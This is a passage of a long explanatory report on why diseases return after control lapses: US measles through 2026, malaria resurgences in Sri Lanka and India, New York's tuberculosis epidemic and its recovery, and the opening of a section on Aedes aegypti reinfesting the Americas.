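The United States had 59 measles cases in 2023, 285 in 2024 and 2,289 in 2025. The 2026 count of 6,943 is the highest since 1991, and hospitals had admitted 775 of those patients, according to Xinhua's *U.S. reports nearly 7,000 measles cases in 2026* (2026). Cases were still rising fast when the year's last reports came in, with 904 added in nine days (Parkinson, *Measles Update*, 2026).

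Counts of both measles cases and deaths are uncertain. Experts widely consider the case reports an undercount because many people with mild illness are never tested (Bettelheim, 2026, *U.S. loses measles elimination status*). In mid-November the CDC listed six deaths for the year, while state health departments reported ten. Contagion Live's *It's Official* (2026) reported that the CDC was working with state epidemiologists on a standard definition of a measles death.

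To establish that a chain of transmission is unbroken, investigators ask patients whom they met, and laboratories compare the genetic code of virus samples. A matching lineage in two states could mean that the virus travelled between them, or that two travellers brought it separately from the same country. ProPublica (2026) analysed genetic data from the Texas and Utah outbreaks and concluded that US officials would struggle to show that measles was not spreading continuously. The Utah outbreak alone had passed one year in June 2026, so researchers expected the decision.

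### Weighing the causes

The measles vaccine still works. Contagion Live reports that only 2% of American measles patients in 2026 had received two doses. Most American children have had both doses, so if the vaccine gave no protection, fully vaccinated children would make up most of the childhood cases.

About 97% of the patients were unvaccinated or had an unknown vaccination status. The CDC combines these two groups, so the figure does not show how many patients were known to be unvaccinated. It also does not distinguish parents who refused the vaccine from those who could not get an appointment.

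School records show that kindergarten coverage fell 2.7 percentage points, from 95.2% in 2019–20 to 92.5% in 2024–25. Over the same period, the share of kindergartners with an exemption from at least one required vaccine rose from about 2.5% to 3.6%. The increase in exemptions can therefore account for at most about two-fifths of the fall, and roughly half of the children without full coverage in 2024–25 had no exemption. Some of them had missed doses during the COVID-19 pandemic or lacked paperwork, and others had parents who were putting off the decision. But national figures may understate the importance of refusal, because exemptions do far more damage when the exempt children are concentrated in the same schools.

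Cost and access mattered greatly in 1989–1991. They probably matter less in the United States now that poorer families can get free doses.

Americans disagree most about the federal government's role. The Salt Lake Tribune reports that the Trump administration cut millions of dollars from state health departments' childhood immunisation programmes and ended funding for research on vaccine hesitancy. Many scientists also blame the administration for spreading misinformation and responding slowly to outbreaks. The federal health department answers that the vaccination gaps opened years earlier, and school figures support that point. Coverage had already fallen to 92.5% in the school year that began before the administration took office, and was 92.4% the year after. Canada also lost its elimination status, because of an outbreak that started in 2024.

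Cuts to health departments could have made outbreaks larger and longer even if they did not create the unprotected population. A department with fewer staff takes longer to trace contacts, and a vaccine dose given after exposure can prevent illness only within about three days. The evidence that cuts had this effect is mostly expert judgement. The administration points to the vaccine doses it has helped deploy, and the CDC says it has put $100 million into state and local health departments to reach affected communities.

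Importation starts outbreaks, but it can't by itself explain the loss of elimination. Travellers have brought measles into the United States every year since 2000, and until 2025 each chain of transmission ended within 12 months. All 466 cases in the Americas in 2024 were imported or linked to an importation, according to an earlier PAHO risk assessment (2026), and the region regained its measles-free status that year. The CDC does report that measles activity is increasing worldwide, which gives the virus more chances to reach a cluster of unprotected people. The person who brings it in is usually an unvaccinated American coming home, and only 19 of the 6,943 cases in 2026 were in international visitors.

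The evidence suggests that measles has returned mainly because clusters of unvaccinated people built up over years. Vaccine refusal appears to be the main reason for the clusters behind the largest North American outbreaks, although missed doses added to the number of unprotected people around them.

### Outbreaks that ended and countries that recovered

The United States came close to losing its measles elimination status in 2019, when it had 1,274 cases. Outbreaks in Orthodox Jewish communities in and around New York had begun the previous autumn. New York City ordered vaccination in parts of Brooklyn, and the state ended religious exemptions from its school vaccination requirements. The outbreaks stopped only weeks short of 12 months.

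Later outbreaks were larger, and some also ended. Texas declared its outbreak over in August 2025. South Carolina did the same in April 2026, after 997 cases and no deaths (Respiratory Therapy, 2026). Vaccination drives and quarantine probably helped, but an outbreak also stops when it runs out of unprotected people to infect, and case counts alone aren't enough to tell how much each contributed. Ending these outbreaks did not save the country's status, because one surviving chain of transmission was enough to lose it.

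To regain measles-free status, a country must interrupt endemic transmission for at least 12 months, give PAHO a plan of corrective action, and strengthen its vaccination, surveillance and outbreak response. Venezuela lost its status in 2018 and regained it in 2023. Brazil lost its status in 2019 and recorded its last endemic case in June 2022, and PAHO judged it free of measles again in November 2024. Both countries took about five years to recover their status, far longer than the 12-month minimum.

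Canada may be the next country where measles returns. Its public-health agency declared the outbreak over in October 2026, after more than 6,400 cases, and PAHO has confirmed that Canada broke the chain of transmission. But Isaac Bogoch, an infectious-disease specialist, warned Beauchemin that the country still has under-vaccinated communities where measles could spread as quickly as it did in 2024 and 2025. People who caught measles or accepted a vaccine during the outbreak now have immunity, but more children who need two doses are born every year.

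## Why malaria came back to Sri Lanka and India

Malaria programmes in the 1950s and 1960s sprayed houses with an insecticide that worked for only about six months, so they had to keep respraying. Sri Lanka and India both used it to cut malaria to a small fraction of its earlier level. Malaria came back to both countries after Sri Lanka chose to stop spraying and India ran short of insecticide.

### The plan to spray and then stop

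In many places, the *Anopheles* mosquitoes that carry malaria rest on indoor walls after biting. DDT sprayed on those walls keeps killing them for months. Earlier pyrethrum sprays had to be repeated every week. DDT needed only one or two rounds a year, so programmes could cover large rural areas, according to *Some Lessons for the Future from the Global Malaria Eradication Programme (1955–1969)* (Nájera, González-Silva and Alonso, 2011).

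DDT works mainly by shortening mosquitoes' lives. After biting an infected person, a mosquito has to live about two more weeks before it can pass the parasite on. If 90% of mosquitoes survive each day, 23% live that long. If spraying lowers daily survival to 70%, fewer than 1% do. Halving the number of mosquitoes only halves the number of bites. George Macdonald made this point with mathematical models in the 1950s, which strengthened the case for a worldwide campaign.

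The idea that spraying could stop after a few years came from Greece. *On the road to eliminate malaria in Sri Lanka* (Karunaweera, Galappaththy and Wirth, 2014) describes how spraying had almost ended transmission in some Greek districts, which suggested that malaria would stay away once spraying stopped. DDT-resistant mosquitoes appeared in another part of the country. Planners concluded that about five years of spraying would be enough, and that continuing much longer would risk making the insecticide ineffective.

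In 1955 the World Health Assembly, the WHO's governing body, approved the Global Malaria Eradication Programme. Its experts divided each national campaign into four phases.

| Phase | Spraying | Other work | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation | None yet | Set up the organisation | When staff and supplies are ready |
| Attack | Every house, usually for about four years | Measure how much malaria remains | When yearly cases fall below 5 per 10,000 people (later 1 per 10,000) |
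| Consolidation | Stops, except around remaining cases | Find, treat and investigate every case | After at least three years, with no new local cases |
| Maintenance | None as a routine | The general health service watches for imported cases | When malaria no longer exists anywhere |

A low case count meant little unless staff were looking for cases, so the experts also required staff to test the blood of more than 10% of the population each year. Yukich and Chitnis (2017) report in *Modelling the implications of stopping vector control for malaria control and elimination* that the experts lowered the limit from 5 cases to 1 because many places that stopped spraying at the higher level had resurgences. The experts meant the figures to guide local judgement, but campaign managers wanted precise instructions and treated the figures as the signal to move to the next phase.

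The programme depended on spraying to eliminate malaria before mosquitoes became resistant and donors lost interest. The United States, which supplied more than 85% of the WHO's special malaria fund, stopped contributing in 1963. Critics had warned in 1955 that people would lose their immunity and be in danger if protection lapsed. An older school of malaria specialists had doubted short campaigns altogether. One of them, Boyd, wrote in 1939 that malaria control "should not be a campaign, it should be a policy".

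Spraying did not remove the pools where mosquitoes bred or close the gaps through which they entered houses. Older programmes had drained marshes and tried to keep mosquitoes from biting people, but the spraying programme dropped these measures as unnecessary, and international money went only to countries that followed its plan. Once the DDT on the walls wore off, mosquitoes again lived long enough to carry the parasite from person to person.

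### Sri Lanka from 1963 to 1969

Sri Lanka, then called Ceylon, looked like an ideal place for the plan. It is an island, its malaria depends mostly on one mosquito species that transmits the parasite rather poorly, and its postal service could deliver blood samples to the central laboratory within a day. It also had a strong reason to act, because an epidemic in 1934–35 had caused over 1.5 million cases and 80,000 deaths, according to *Technical and operational underpinnings of malaria elimination from Sri Lanka*.

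DDT spraying began in Sri Lanka in 1945, and recorded malaria cases fell from 2.8 million in 1946 to 91,990 in 1953. *Malaria Control and Elimination in Sri Lanka* recounts that the government reduced spraying in 1954 because there was so little malaria, but quickly sent the teams back when cases rose. In 1958 the country joined the global malaria programme. In May 1960, health workers tested a fifth of the island's infants and found no malaria. In 1963 the country recorded 17 cases, 11 of which were caught abroad.

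Karunaweera and colleagues write that spraying stopped in April 1963 everywhere except around jungle areas. Cohen and colleagues date the end of spraying to 1964, when Sri Lanka formally entered the consolidation phase. The withdrawal may have happened in stages, since new cases appeared within months and teams resumed spraying in the affected areas. *Analysis of Historical Trends and Recent Elimination of Malaria from Sri Lanka* also reports that the authorities disbanded many of the spray teams.

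Sri Lanka had 150 cases in 1964 and 538,000 in 1969, a fivefold increase every year on average. If a generation of infection takes one to three months, the average R (the number of new infections each one causes) was about 1.15 to 1.5. Steady growth would have produced some 20,000 cases in 1967, or 5,000 a quarter, but officials recorded only 800 between July and September of that year. The epidemic may have sped up later, but surveillance was probably also missing a large share of infections.

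Most of the recorded infections were with *Plasmodium vivax*, a malaria parasite that can lie dormant in the liver and cause illness again long after the first attack. *Contextualizing Public Health Interventions in Eliminating Endemic Diseases* describes a hidden reservoir of this parasite in the population. Cases were first found mainly in new farming settlements and development projects. The infection then reached a gem-mining centre and the pilgrimage town of Kataragama, where people gathered from many districts and then carried it home. It eventually affected about three-fifths of the country. Only 58 people are known to have died, largely because *P. vivax* is much less dangerous than *Plasmodium falciparum*, the deadliest malaria parasite.

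Nájera and colleagues criticise the surveillance system for failing to react to four years of clear deterioration and for ignoring thirty years of knowledge about the timing of Sri Lankan epidemics. The main malaria mosquito breeds in still or slow-moving water, and in droughts it spreads into wetter districts because rivers shrink into pools. Epidemics had therefore long recurred every three to five years, so a handful of cases in a quiet year was weak evidence that transmission had ended for good.

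Karunaweera and colleagues think the exact cause of the failure is unclear, partly because few records survive. Migration and undetected carriers probably contributed. The end of spraying is still the best explanation for the timing, especially since malaria also rose after the smaller cut in 1954.

Scientists first found DDT-resistant mosquitoes in Sri Lanka in 1969, when the epidemic was already under way. Resistance gives mosquitoes no advantage where nobody is spraying, so it can't explain why cases began to rise in places where spraying had stopped. But it did make the response harder. *Prevention of re-establishment of malaria* reports that DDT failed because of resistance when the spray teams returned. *Epochal changes in the association between malaria epidemics and El Niño* reports that renewed control cut cases markedly after 1969, which suggests that DDT still had some effect at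 first. But another epidemic in 1975 caused 400,700 cases, and in 1977 the country switched to another insecticide, malathion. An epidemic in 1987 reached 680,000 cases, more than in 1969.

### India from 1965 to 1976

India had an estimated 75 million malaria cases and 800,000 deaths a year at independence in 1947. It began a national control programme in 1953 and turned it into an eradication programme in 1958. USAID, the US aid agency, supplied DDT and other materials on long-term loan. *Malaria resurgence in India* (Sharma and Mehrotra, 1986) reports that the programme had cleared malaria from 88% of the area by 1964.

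The official counts for the next few years come from the *Twenty-first Report* (1972) of the parliamentary Public Accounts Committee, which examined why the programme had fallen behind. The 1976 and 1981 figures come from a later inquiry by the committee (1984).

| Year | Recorded cases in India |
|---|---|
| 1963 | 87,306 |
| 1964 | 112,912 |
| 1965 | 100,185 |
| 1966 | 148,156 |
| 1967 | 278,621 |
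| 1976 | 6.5 million |
| 1981 | 2.7 million |

Cohen and colleagues identify DDT supply as a likely key factor. When USAID's commitment ended, India could not buy or make enough DDT to fill the gap, and in 1965–66 its supply fell more than 30% short. In a hypothetical district with an R0 of 3, where full spraying blocks 80% of transmission, R is 0.6. If 30% of the houses go unsprayed, spraying blocks only 56% of transmission and R rises to 1.32. A shortfall of this size can therefore turn a shrinking epidemic into a growing one.

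Late deliveries made the shortage worse, because DDT that arrived after the transmission season could not protect people that season. The parliamentary committee found that in every year since 1964–65, insecticide had arrived seven months to two years after officials first proposed buying it.

India also paid for its response to the first outbreaks out of the existing budget, and the health ministry later admitted that this had not worked. Districts that had finished spraying had to start again temporarily, and these returns covered 12 million people in 1965 and nearly 32 million in 1967. In 1968–69 the ministry formally moved about 71 of the country's 393 operational units back to the attack phase. According to the Public Accounts Committee's *Hundred and First Report* (1970), each unit covered 1.3 to 1.5 million people, so the move affected areas with roughly 100 million people. The estimated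 cost of finishing the programme rose from 192 million rupees to 917 million, although the ministry said the first figure would not have paid for even two years.

More spraying helped where it happened. In twelve districts of Uttar Pradesh that had returned to the attack phase, cases fell from 3,285 in 1967 to 337 in 1969. But the national programme soon faced new shortages. Nájera and colleagues describe how oil shortages in the 1970s raised insecticide prices while UNICEF and other agencies moved their support from malaria to general health services. With control weakened, unusual weather in 1975–76 contributed to severe epidemics. In March 1976 the government told the Rajya Sabha (1976), the upper house of parliament, that insecticides were in very short supply and that surveillance staff had become slack because people thought malaria was gone.

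The shortage of DDT was one of several causes. Foreign experts had already reported patchy spraying in 1960, and many districts lacked the health workers to find cases once spraying stopped. The original plan also left out the towns, where a different mosquito, *Anopheles stephensi*, was spreading malaria. *A historical perspective of malaria policy and control in India* (Sam, Karmakar and colleagues, 2024) cites a study from Tamil Nadu in which urban areas had about 80% of the cases between 1964 and 1967. Elsewhere, indoor spraying had never been enough. About 40 units still had over half of India's cases in 1969, after 11 to 17 years of spraying.

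Historians of the programme disagree about the role of insecticide resistance. Sam and colleagues list it among the causes of the 1976 peak. Sharma and Mehrotra found that outbreaks began before resistance was a serious problem, and that malaria also returned in regions without resistant mosquitoes and in towns that did not rely on insecticide. The order of events supports Sharma and Mehrotra on how the resurgence began. Resistance probably contributed more to the later growth in cases, since by 1969 it was already increasing them in parts of Gujarat and Maharashtra.

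Nobody knows how close India came to its old level of malaria. The 75 million cases of 1947 were an estimate of all malaria in the country, while the 6.5 million of 1976 included only officially recorded cases. *Burden of Malaria in India* (2007) compares official counts with separate surveys in several states and finds that the counts missed 68% to 98% of cases. Recorded cases rose by an average of about 46% a year between 1965 and 1976, much more slowly than in Sri Lanka. Spraying never stopped everywhere in India at once, and many areas remained under at least partial control.

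### Withdrawal in Nigeria and Uganda

In both countries, weather, migration and administrative trouble coincided with the loss of spraying, so we can't tell from their histories how much of the resurgence the loss of spraying caused. The evidence from two African programmes is clearer because malaria changed soon after workers withdrew a measure that had been suppressing it.

The Garki project, in a part of northern Nigeria with very intense malaria transmission, combined indoor spraying with preventive drugs. The share of people carrying the parasite fell below 5%. When the project ended both measures, as planned, the share returned to its earlier level of around 50%. Cohen and colleagues date this resurgence to 1974–75. A few years of suppression had not lowered the level of malaria that local conditions could support.

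Greenwood and colleagues report that malaria rose rapidly in Uganda after a successful programme of spraying and treated bed nets stopped spraying, and that control improved again when spraying resumed. Weather is much less likely to explain both changes than a wet year would be to explain the rise alone, because the weather would have had to worsen just as spraying stopped and improve just as it restarted.

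Malaria can also take many years to return. Yukich and Chitnis describe a controlled study in an area with little malaria, where the mosquitoes preferred to bite animals. Three years of intensive spraying had cut cases by nearly 90%. After the spraying stopped, mosquito numbers took about five years to match those in an unsprayed area, and malaria took nearly ten. A follow-up of two or three years would have missed most of the return.

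### Why a second campaign is harder

Spraying kills susceptible mosquitoes and leaves resistant ones to breed, so resistance becomes more common with use. Resistance can raise R as much as a supply shortage does. In the invented district above, R rises from 0.6 to 1.32 if 30% of the mosquitoes can survive the insecticide, even when teams spray every house on time. Mosquitoes can also adapt by avoiding treated walls, as researchers confirmed in southern Mexico in the mid-1960s.

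DDT was unusually cheap, so switching to another insecticide raised costs. In India in 1994–95, spraying malathion cost about four times as much per person as spraying DDT, according to Down To Earth's *Back with a vengeance*. Malathion also poisoned spray workers who had not followed the safety rules, and some districts had to suspend its use. Mosquitoes can also become resistant to the replacements. By 2008, mosquitoes in two regions of India resisted four insecticides, and in several parts of central India they resisted three.

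Drug resistance removes a second means of control. A person whose treatment fails can go on infecting mosquitoes for months. Scientists confirmed in 1960 that some *P. falciparum* parasites resisted chloroquine, the standard drug, but the global programme gave this little weight because it expected spraying to end transmission. Resistance reached India in 1973 and Sri Lanka later. In Sri Lanka, the share of cases caused by *P. falciparum* rose from about 5% to more than 25% over several decades, so later epidemics included more of the dangerous form of the disease.

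Skilled staff had also become scarce. The eradication programme had turned malaria scientists into managers of a fixed routine, and many professionals left. Few new ones trained because the disease seemed about to disappear. Nájera and colleagues found that shrinking programmes kept working in the areas they had protected best, to preserve past gains, which left fewer resources for the places with the most malaria.

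Control was still possible despite these obstacles. In South Africa, DDT had removed the mosquito *Anopheles funestus* from much of its range. The country then switched to pyrethroids, another class of insecticide, and the species later returned with resistance to them. Malaria rose, then fell again after South Africa went back to DDT and changed its antimalarial drugs, according to Smith and colleagues. Cohen and colleagues likewise judge that resistance has historically mattered less than weak funding and poor execution, though they acknowledge that it could matter more in longer programmes.

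### When elimination holds

Many countries reduced their control measures and stayed free of malaria. Smith and colleagues found four resurgences among 50 countries that had eliminated malaria, and two of the four have since ended in elimination again. They estimate that the potential for transmission in such countries has fallen at least fiftyfold since malaria was common there.

Besides wealth and prompt treatment of new cases, geography helps to explain this stability. Travellers bring most imported infections to cities, which have few suitable mosquitoes per resident. Smith and colleagues estimate that in over half of the countries with malaria, average transmission is over 100 times as high in places more than four hours from a large town as in the towns. Once a country eliminates malaria from those remote places, few travellers bring it back there. Sri Lanka never eliminated the parasite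 in the 1960s, and people carried it to the mines and new settlements of the dry zone. Average R is low in countries that eliminated malaria partly because most imported cases arrive in cities, so a remote district could still have an explosive outbreak.

The countries that succeeded were not representative. Nájera and colleagues point out that none of the countries on the WHO's register had been highly malarious throughout, and many had decades of earlier control and a working rural health service. Some of the islands on the register depend on tourism and still pay for continuous, expensive mosquito control, so they are not evidence that control can stop.

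Yukich and Chitnis ran 100,776 simulations of malaria based on a community of 10,000 people in western Kenya. In most of them, health workers handed out bed nets four times over nine years and then stopped, and the simulation continued for another 20 years. Nets act much like spraying because they also kill mosquitoes indoors. Malaria resurged in 36% of the runs that had eliminated it and in 95% of those that had not. The 95% figure overstates the effect of withdrawal, because about three-quarters of the runs without elimination had never had any nets and malaria had simply continued in them.

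The conditions mattered a great deal, as the lowest and highest values that Yukich and Chitnis tested show.

| Condition | Lowest value | Runs with resurgence | Highest value | Runs with resurgence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infectious bites per adult per year before control | 0.1 | 22% | 5 | 90% |
| Imported infections per 1,000 people per year | 0.1 | 37% | 10 | 69% |
| Share of malaria cases treated effectively | 20% | 65% | 80% | 45% |

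The predicted risk of resurgence fell below 25% only when people had received less than one infectious bite a year before control began, few infections came from outside the area, control had already reduced malaria to a low level, and health workers kept looking for cases. Transmission in much of Africa was far more intense than this.

The percentages depend on the mix of cases that Yukich and Chitnis chose to simulate, so they are not forecasts for real countries. They are still higher than the 8% of eliminating countries in which malaria resurged, perhaps because the model kept the community's underlying conditions fixed for 20 years. In real countries, people built better houses, drained land and moved into cities, and these changes remained after spraying stopped.

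Sri Lanka eventually eliminated malaria. Cases declined steadily from 1999, partly during a civil war, and the country has had no locally acquired infections since November 2012. The WHO certified it malaria-free in 2016. Sri Lanka recorded 23 local infections in 2012, compared with 6 in 1963, but this time the health service kept searching for infections after the numbers fell. It promptly treated both patients and symptomless carriers, used mosquito control selectively and watched for parasites arriving with migrant workers, soldiers and pilgrims.

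That work has to continue as long as people bring malaria in from abroad. *Malaria Elimination in Suriname, Timor‐Leste and Georgia* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about three countries that eliminated the disease more recently. Two years before Sri Lanka's certification, Karunaweera and colleagues warned that policymakers and field staff were already losing interest as cases fell, while dengue, which made far more people ill, competed for the same money.

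## How tuberculosis returned to New York after services were cut

Tuberculosis can stay in a person for decades without causing illness, and curing it takes months of medication. Control therefore depends on staff who find patients, keep them on treatment and test the people around them. New York City let that workforce shrink in the 1970s. Tuberculosis had been declining there for most of the century, but cases nearly tripled between 1978 and 1992.

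### Latent infection and months of treatment

The bacterium that causes tuberculosis spreads through the air. Most people who catch it develop a latent infection, in which they test positive on a skin or blood test but are not sick and cannot infect others, according to the Massachusetts Department of Public Health's *Summary Tuberculosis Disease Statistics for the Year 2025*. Roughly one in ten later develops active disease, usually in the lungs, and can then spread it by coughing. Active disease can develop within a year or after several decades, so a city would keep having cases for many years even if all spread stopped today.

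Healthbeat (2025) reports that patients with active disease typically take antibiotics every day for many months. They often feel well within weeks, and many see little reason to continue. In New York, every patient has a case manager who explains the treatment and makes sure the patient keeps appointments. Contact tracers look for people who may have caught the infection.

This work lowers R, which for tuberculosis is roughly

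R = people infected per month × months infectious × share of infected people who fall ill.

Suppose a patient infects one person a month and one in ten of those people later falls ill. If treatment ends the infectious period after four months, R is 0.4. If the patient drops out, relapses and is infectious for twelve months in total, R is 1.2.

### Spending cuts and the rise in cases

In 1969 the US government provided more than $20 million in grants for tuberculosis control. Between 1970 and 1972 it phased these out in favour of general grants, which states spent on tuberculosis only if they considered it a priority (Reichman 1991, *The U-shaped Curve of Concern*). Dedicated federal grants resumed in 1982 at $1 million. They had reached only $9.1 million by 1991, although Congress had authorised $36 million.

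New York spent $40 million a year on tuberculosis from 1968 to 1973, but only $23–25 million in 1978, after a severe fiscal crisis. Consumer prices had risen by nearly half since 1973, so the real cut was about 60%. In 1979 the state ended a contract that had paid for half of the programme. Hospitals had already closed tuberculosis wards because antibiotics let patients finish treatment at home, which made the clinics more important. Before the epidemic, the city's tuberculosis bureau had shrunk to 140 staff and eight clinics, according to Kaufman (2023), in *New York City struggling to contain rising TB cases*.

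The annual counts come from the New York City Department of Health and Mental Hygiene's *Bureau of Tuberculosis Control Information Summary 2003*.

| Year | Cases | Year | Cases | Year | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1978 | 1,307 | 1983 | 1,651 | 1988 | 2,317 |
| 1979 | 1,530 | 1984 | 1,629 | 1989 | 2,545 |
| 1980 | 1,514 | 1985 | 1,843 | 1990 | 3,520 |
| 1981 | 1,582 | 1986 | 2,223 | 1991 | 3,673 |
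| 1982 | 1,594 | 1987 | 2,197 | 1992 | 3,811 |

Recorded tuberculosis cases in New York fell 39% in the two years before their low point in 1978, perhaps partly because the city had fewer staff to find them during the fiscal crisis. Cases rose by only 6% between 1979 and 1984, which would have been easy to dismiss, but more than doubled over the next eight years. Deaths from tuberculosis rose from 121 in 1979 to 256 in 1990.

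### Patients lost from treatment in Harlem

Brudney and Dobkin (1991), in *Resurgent tuberculosis in New York City*, followed 224 consecutive tuberculosis patients admitted to Harlem Hospital in the first nine months of 1988. The hospital discharged 178 of them on treatment, and 159 (89%) lost contact before completing it. Within a year, 48 of the 178 were back in hospital with active tuberculosis. Doctors discharged 40 of these on treatment again, and at least 35 lost contact again.

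About two-thirds of the 224 patients were homeless or had unstable housing, and a similar share injected drugs or used crack cocaine. Half had HIV or an illness related to it. When Brudney and Dobkin analysed these characteristics together, they found that homeless patients and alcoholics were more likely to abandon treatment. Patients with AIDS or a related illness were less likely to, so AIDS can't explain the high dropout rate.

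The 89% figure comes from Central Harlem and does not describe the whole city. Central Harlem was one of the worst-affected areas, with a tuberculosis rate in 1993 more than three times the city average. Brudney and Dobkin also had no matching group of patients from before the cuts, so their study shows how badly follow-up worked in 1988 but not how much it had deteriorated. Reichman nevertheless saw the findings as evidence of "the total failure of a public health system", because doctors already knew how to cure these patients.

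### How interrupted treatment breeds drug resistance

A diseased cavity in the lung can contain about 100 million bacteria. By chance, roughly one in a million resists isoniazid, one of the two main drugs, and one in 100 million resists rifampin, the other. Isoniazid alone would leave about 100 survivors, and rifampin alone about one. Resistance to both is so rare that almost certainly no bacteria in a patient would survive the two drugs taken together.

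A patient who takes the drugs irregularly may in effect be taking only one of them for a while. If that drug is isoniazid, the 100 survivors multiply and fill the cavity with bacteria that resist isoniazid. By the time there are 100 million again, one or so will also resist rifampin, and another interrupted course can let that one take over. The patient then has multidrug-resistant tuberculosis, which doctors at the time had to treat with weaker and more toxic drugs, often for well over a year. The patient can also pass the resistant strain to other people.

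In April 1991, a survey of New York patients with positive tuberculosis cultures found multidrug-resistant tuberculosis in 30% of those who had been treated before and 7% of those who had not. The higher rate among previously treated patients is consistent with resistance developing when treatment was interrupted. Most of the patients with resistant tuberculosis who had never been treated must have caught strains that were already resistant. Salfinger (2012) reports in *Global Tuberculosis Control* that New York had 3% of the US population but 61% of the country's multidrug-resistant cases in the first quarter of 1991. The city counted 441 such cases in 1992, about 12% of its tuberculosis cases that year.

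### Cuts, HIV, shelters and immigration

Immigration was not the main cause of the resurgence. In 1992 the city recorded 3,132 patients born in the United States and 676 born elsewhere. Even if no patients had been foreign-born in 1978, those 676 would make up only 27% of the increase since then.

HIV contributed far more. It weakens the immune system, so a latent infection is much more likely to become active. At least 1,281 of the patients in 1992 had HIV, equal to about half of the increase since 1978, and others had HIV without knowing it. But the remaining 2,530 cases were nearly twice the 1978 total. The timing also suggests more than one cause. The long decline ended in about 1979, two years before doctors first described AIDS, while the steep rise came in the second half of the 1980s, when HIV was widespread.

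Crowded shelters and jails let one infectious person expose many others. The clearest measurements come from a 2003 outbreak at a shelter for homeless men from New York. Health workers found 18 cases among the residents, 12 of them with a strain that matched another resident's. About half of the residents they tested had been infected at some time. Laboratories did not routinely compare strains in the 1980s, so nobody knows what share of that decade's epidemic began in shelters and jails.

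The effects of these causes also multiplied. Service cuts lengthened the time that patients were infectious, crowding increased the number of people they infected, and HIV raised the share who fell ill. If each case leads to an average of 0.8 new cases (R = 0.8), a 20% increase in one of these factors raises R to 0.96 and cases keep falling, but a 20% increase in two of them raises it to 1.15 and cases rise. In that case both increases are necessary for the resurgence, so there is no correct way to divide the blame between them.

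The cuts may have worsened the other causes too. In *The impact of New York City's 1975 fiscal crisis*, Freudenberg, Fahs and colleagues (2006) argue that the budget decisions of those years contributed to the city's epidemics of HIV and homicide as well as tuberculosis. City records show which patients had HIV and where they were born, but not how many would have stayed healthy if the clinics had kept their staff.

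### The recovery

Federal, state and city governments paid for a much larger programme, and the bureau grew to more than 600 staff. Its main method was directly observed treatment, in which a health worker watches the patient swallow each dose. *Tuberculosis in New York City* (Frieden, Fujiwara and colleagues, 1995) reports that the number of patients treated this way rose from fewer than 100 to nearly 1,300, while cases fell 21% between 1992 and 1994. Multidrug-resistant cases fell much faster, from 441 to 176.

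Cases fell most in the groups where recent spread was most likely. Cases dropped by more than 20% among homeless people, people with HIV and patients with multidrug-resistant strains. They rose among elderly and foreign-born people, whose illness more often came from an infection acquired years before. Frieden and colleagues checked for unreported cases and found very few. They concluded that the city had interrupted the spread of tuberculosis, mainly because more patients were completing treatment.

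Frieden led the programme that the study assessed, and the city had no comparison group. Hospitals, shelters and jails were also working to stop infections at the time, so the separate effect of observed treatment is uncertain. But the recovery is the best evidence that services mattered. Tuberculosis cases among people known to have HIV fell from 1,281 in 1992 to 801 in 1995, before effective combination drugs for HIV became available. AIDS deaths probably explain some of that fall, because many of the people most vulnerable to tuberculosis had died.

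Total cases did not drop below their 1978 level until 2001. By 2003, cases among people born in the United States had fallen 89% from their 1992 level, while cases among people born abroad had risen slightly.

### The cost of rebuilding

Bringing the epidemic under control cost more than $1 billion, according to the advocacy organisation Treatment Action Group (2018). The cuts had probably saved less, although the comparison is rough. In 1973 the city spent about $19,000 per case. Matching that in 1978, after inflation, would have cost about $36 million, compared with the $24 million actually spent. If cases and the funding gap had both stayed at their 1978 levels through 1992, the cuts would have saved about $380 million in 1992 prices, or about $740 million if nobody had replaced the state's half of the budget after 1979. Neither estimate accounts for the additional illness and deaths.

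The cost of treating individual patients makes a stronger case for steady funding. *Directly observed therapy for tuberculosis* reports that treating one multidrug-resistant patient costs $200,000, enough to pay for observed treatment for 700 people. That is less than $300 each, which looks too low for months of visits. Even at ten times that price, preventing one resistant case would save enough to pay for observed treatment for 70 people.

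### Cases and funding since the recovery

The city cut its programme again as cases declined. Treatment Action Group told city officials that city funding for tuberculosis fell from an inflation-adjusted $16.43 million in 2007 to $8.59 million in 2018. Cases fell by 39% over the same period, so these cuts did not bring a quick resurgence. By 2023 the bureau had 151 budgeted staff, a few grant-funded posts and three clinics. Employees told Kaufman that waiting times were growing, and one described an infectious patient who had waited more than a week for an examination.

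The latest counts come from Angulo, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *New York City Annual Tuberculosis (TB) Summary 2025*.

| Year | Cases |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 444 |
| 2021 | 529 |
| 2022 | 535 |
| 2023 | 679 |
| 2024 | 832 |
| 2025 | 743 |

The 2020 figure is probably too low because the COVID-19 pandemic disrupted testing, but the 2024 total was still the highest since 2008. This rise differs from the one in the 1980s. About 90% of patients in 2025 were born abroad, and only 14% had a strain similar enough to another patient's to suggest recent spread. Most recent cases therefore probably come from infections acquired many years ago or before the patient reached New York, although slow diagnosis gives each patient more time to infect others. The city found just 10 new multidrug-resistant cases in 2025. Of the patients counted in 2024, 83% completed treatment and 7% dropped out of contact.

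The fall of 89 cases from 2024 to 2025 is weak evidence that control has improved. Cases among people who had been in the country for less than a year fell by 84, so fewer new arrivals could explain most of the drop. Angulo and colleagues also include a warning from Joseph Burzynski, the head of the bureau, that some New Yorkers may be avoiding care because of its cost or their immigration status.

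A shorter treatment may reduce the follow-up that patients with latent infection need. In 2025 the city's clinics began offering a one-month course in place of courses lasting three to nine months. Of the 337 patients who started it that year, 75% had finished by February 2026, compared with 51% of those who began the longer treatments at the clinics in 2002. The two groups may differ in other ways, but a shorter course gives patients less time to drop out.

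The city's health department lost more than $100 million in federal funding in 2025, including money for a laboratory that tested for tuberculosis, according to Healthbeat's *Health leaders, advocates applaud partial restoration of Article 6 funding* (2026). citymeetings.nyc's *Council Member Schulman questions DOHMH on tuberculosis funding and cases* (2025) reports that the city set aside $7.2 million for fiscal year 2026 to hire case managers, expand contact tracing and staff the three clinics. The next year's budget plan proposed making the same amount permanent, enough to support 79 existing posts, according to Lazaro-Rodriguez's *Report on the Fiscal 2027 Executive Plan* (2026). Burzynski expects that cuts to American foreign aid will increase tuberculosis abroad and eventually bring more cases to New York.

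## How Aedes aegypti reinfested the Americas

*Aedes aegypti*, the mosquito that spreads yellow fever and dengue in cities, lives in and around people's homes. A campaign that began in 1947 cleared it from most of Latin America in about 15 years. The United States and several other countries never got rid of it, and by the mid-1990s it had reinfested almost every country that had eliminated it.

### A mosquito that breeds in household containers

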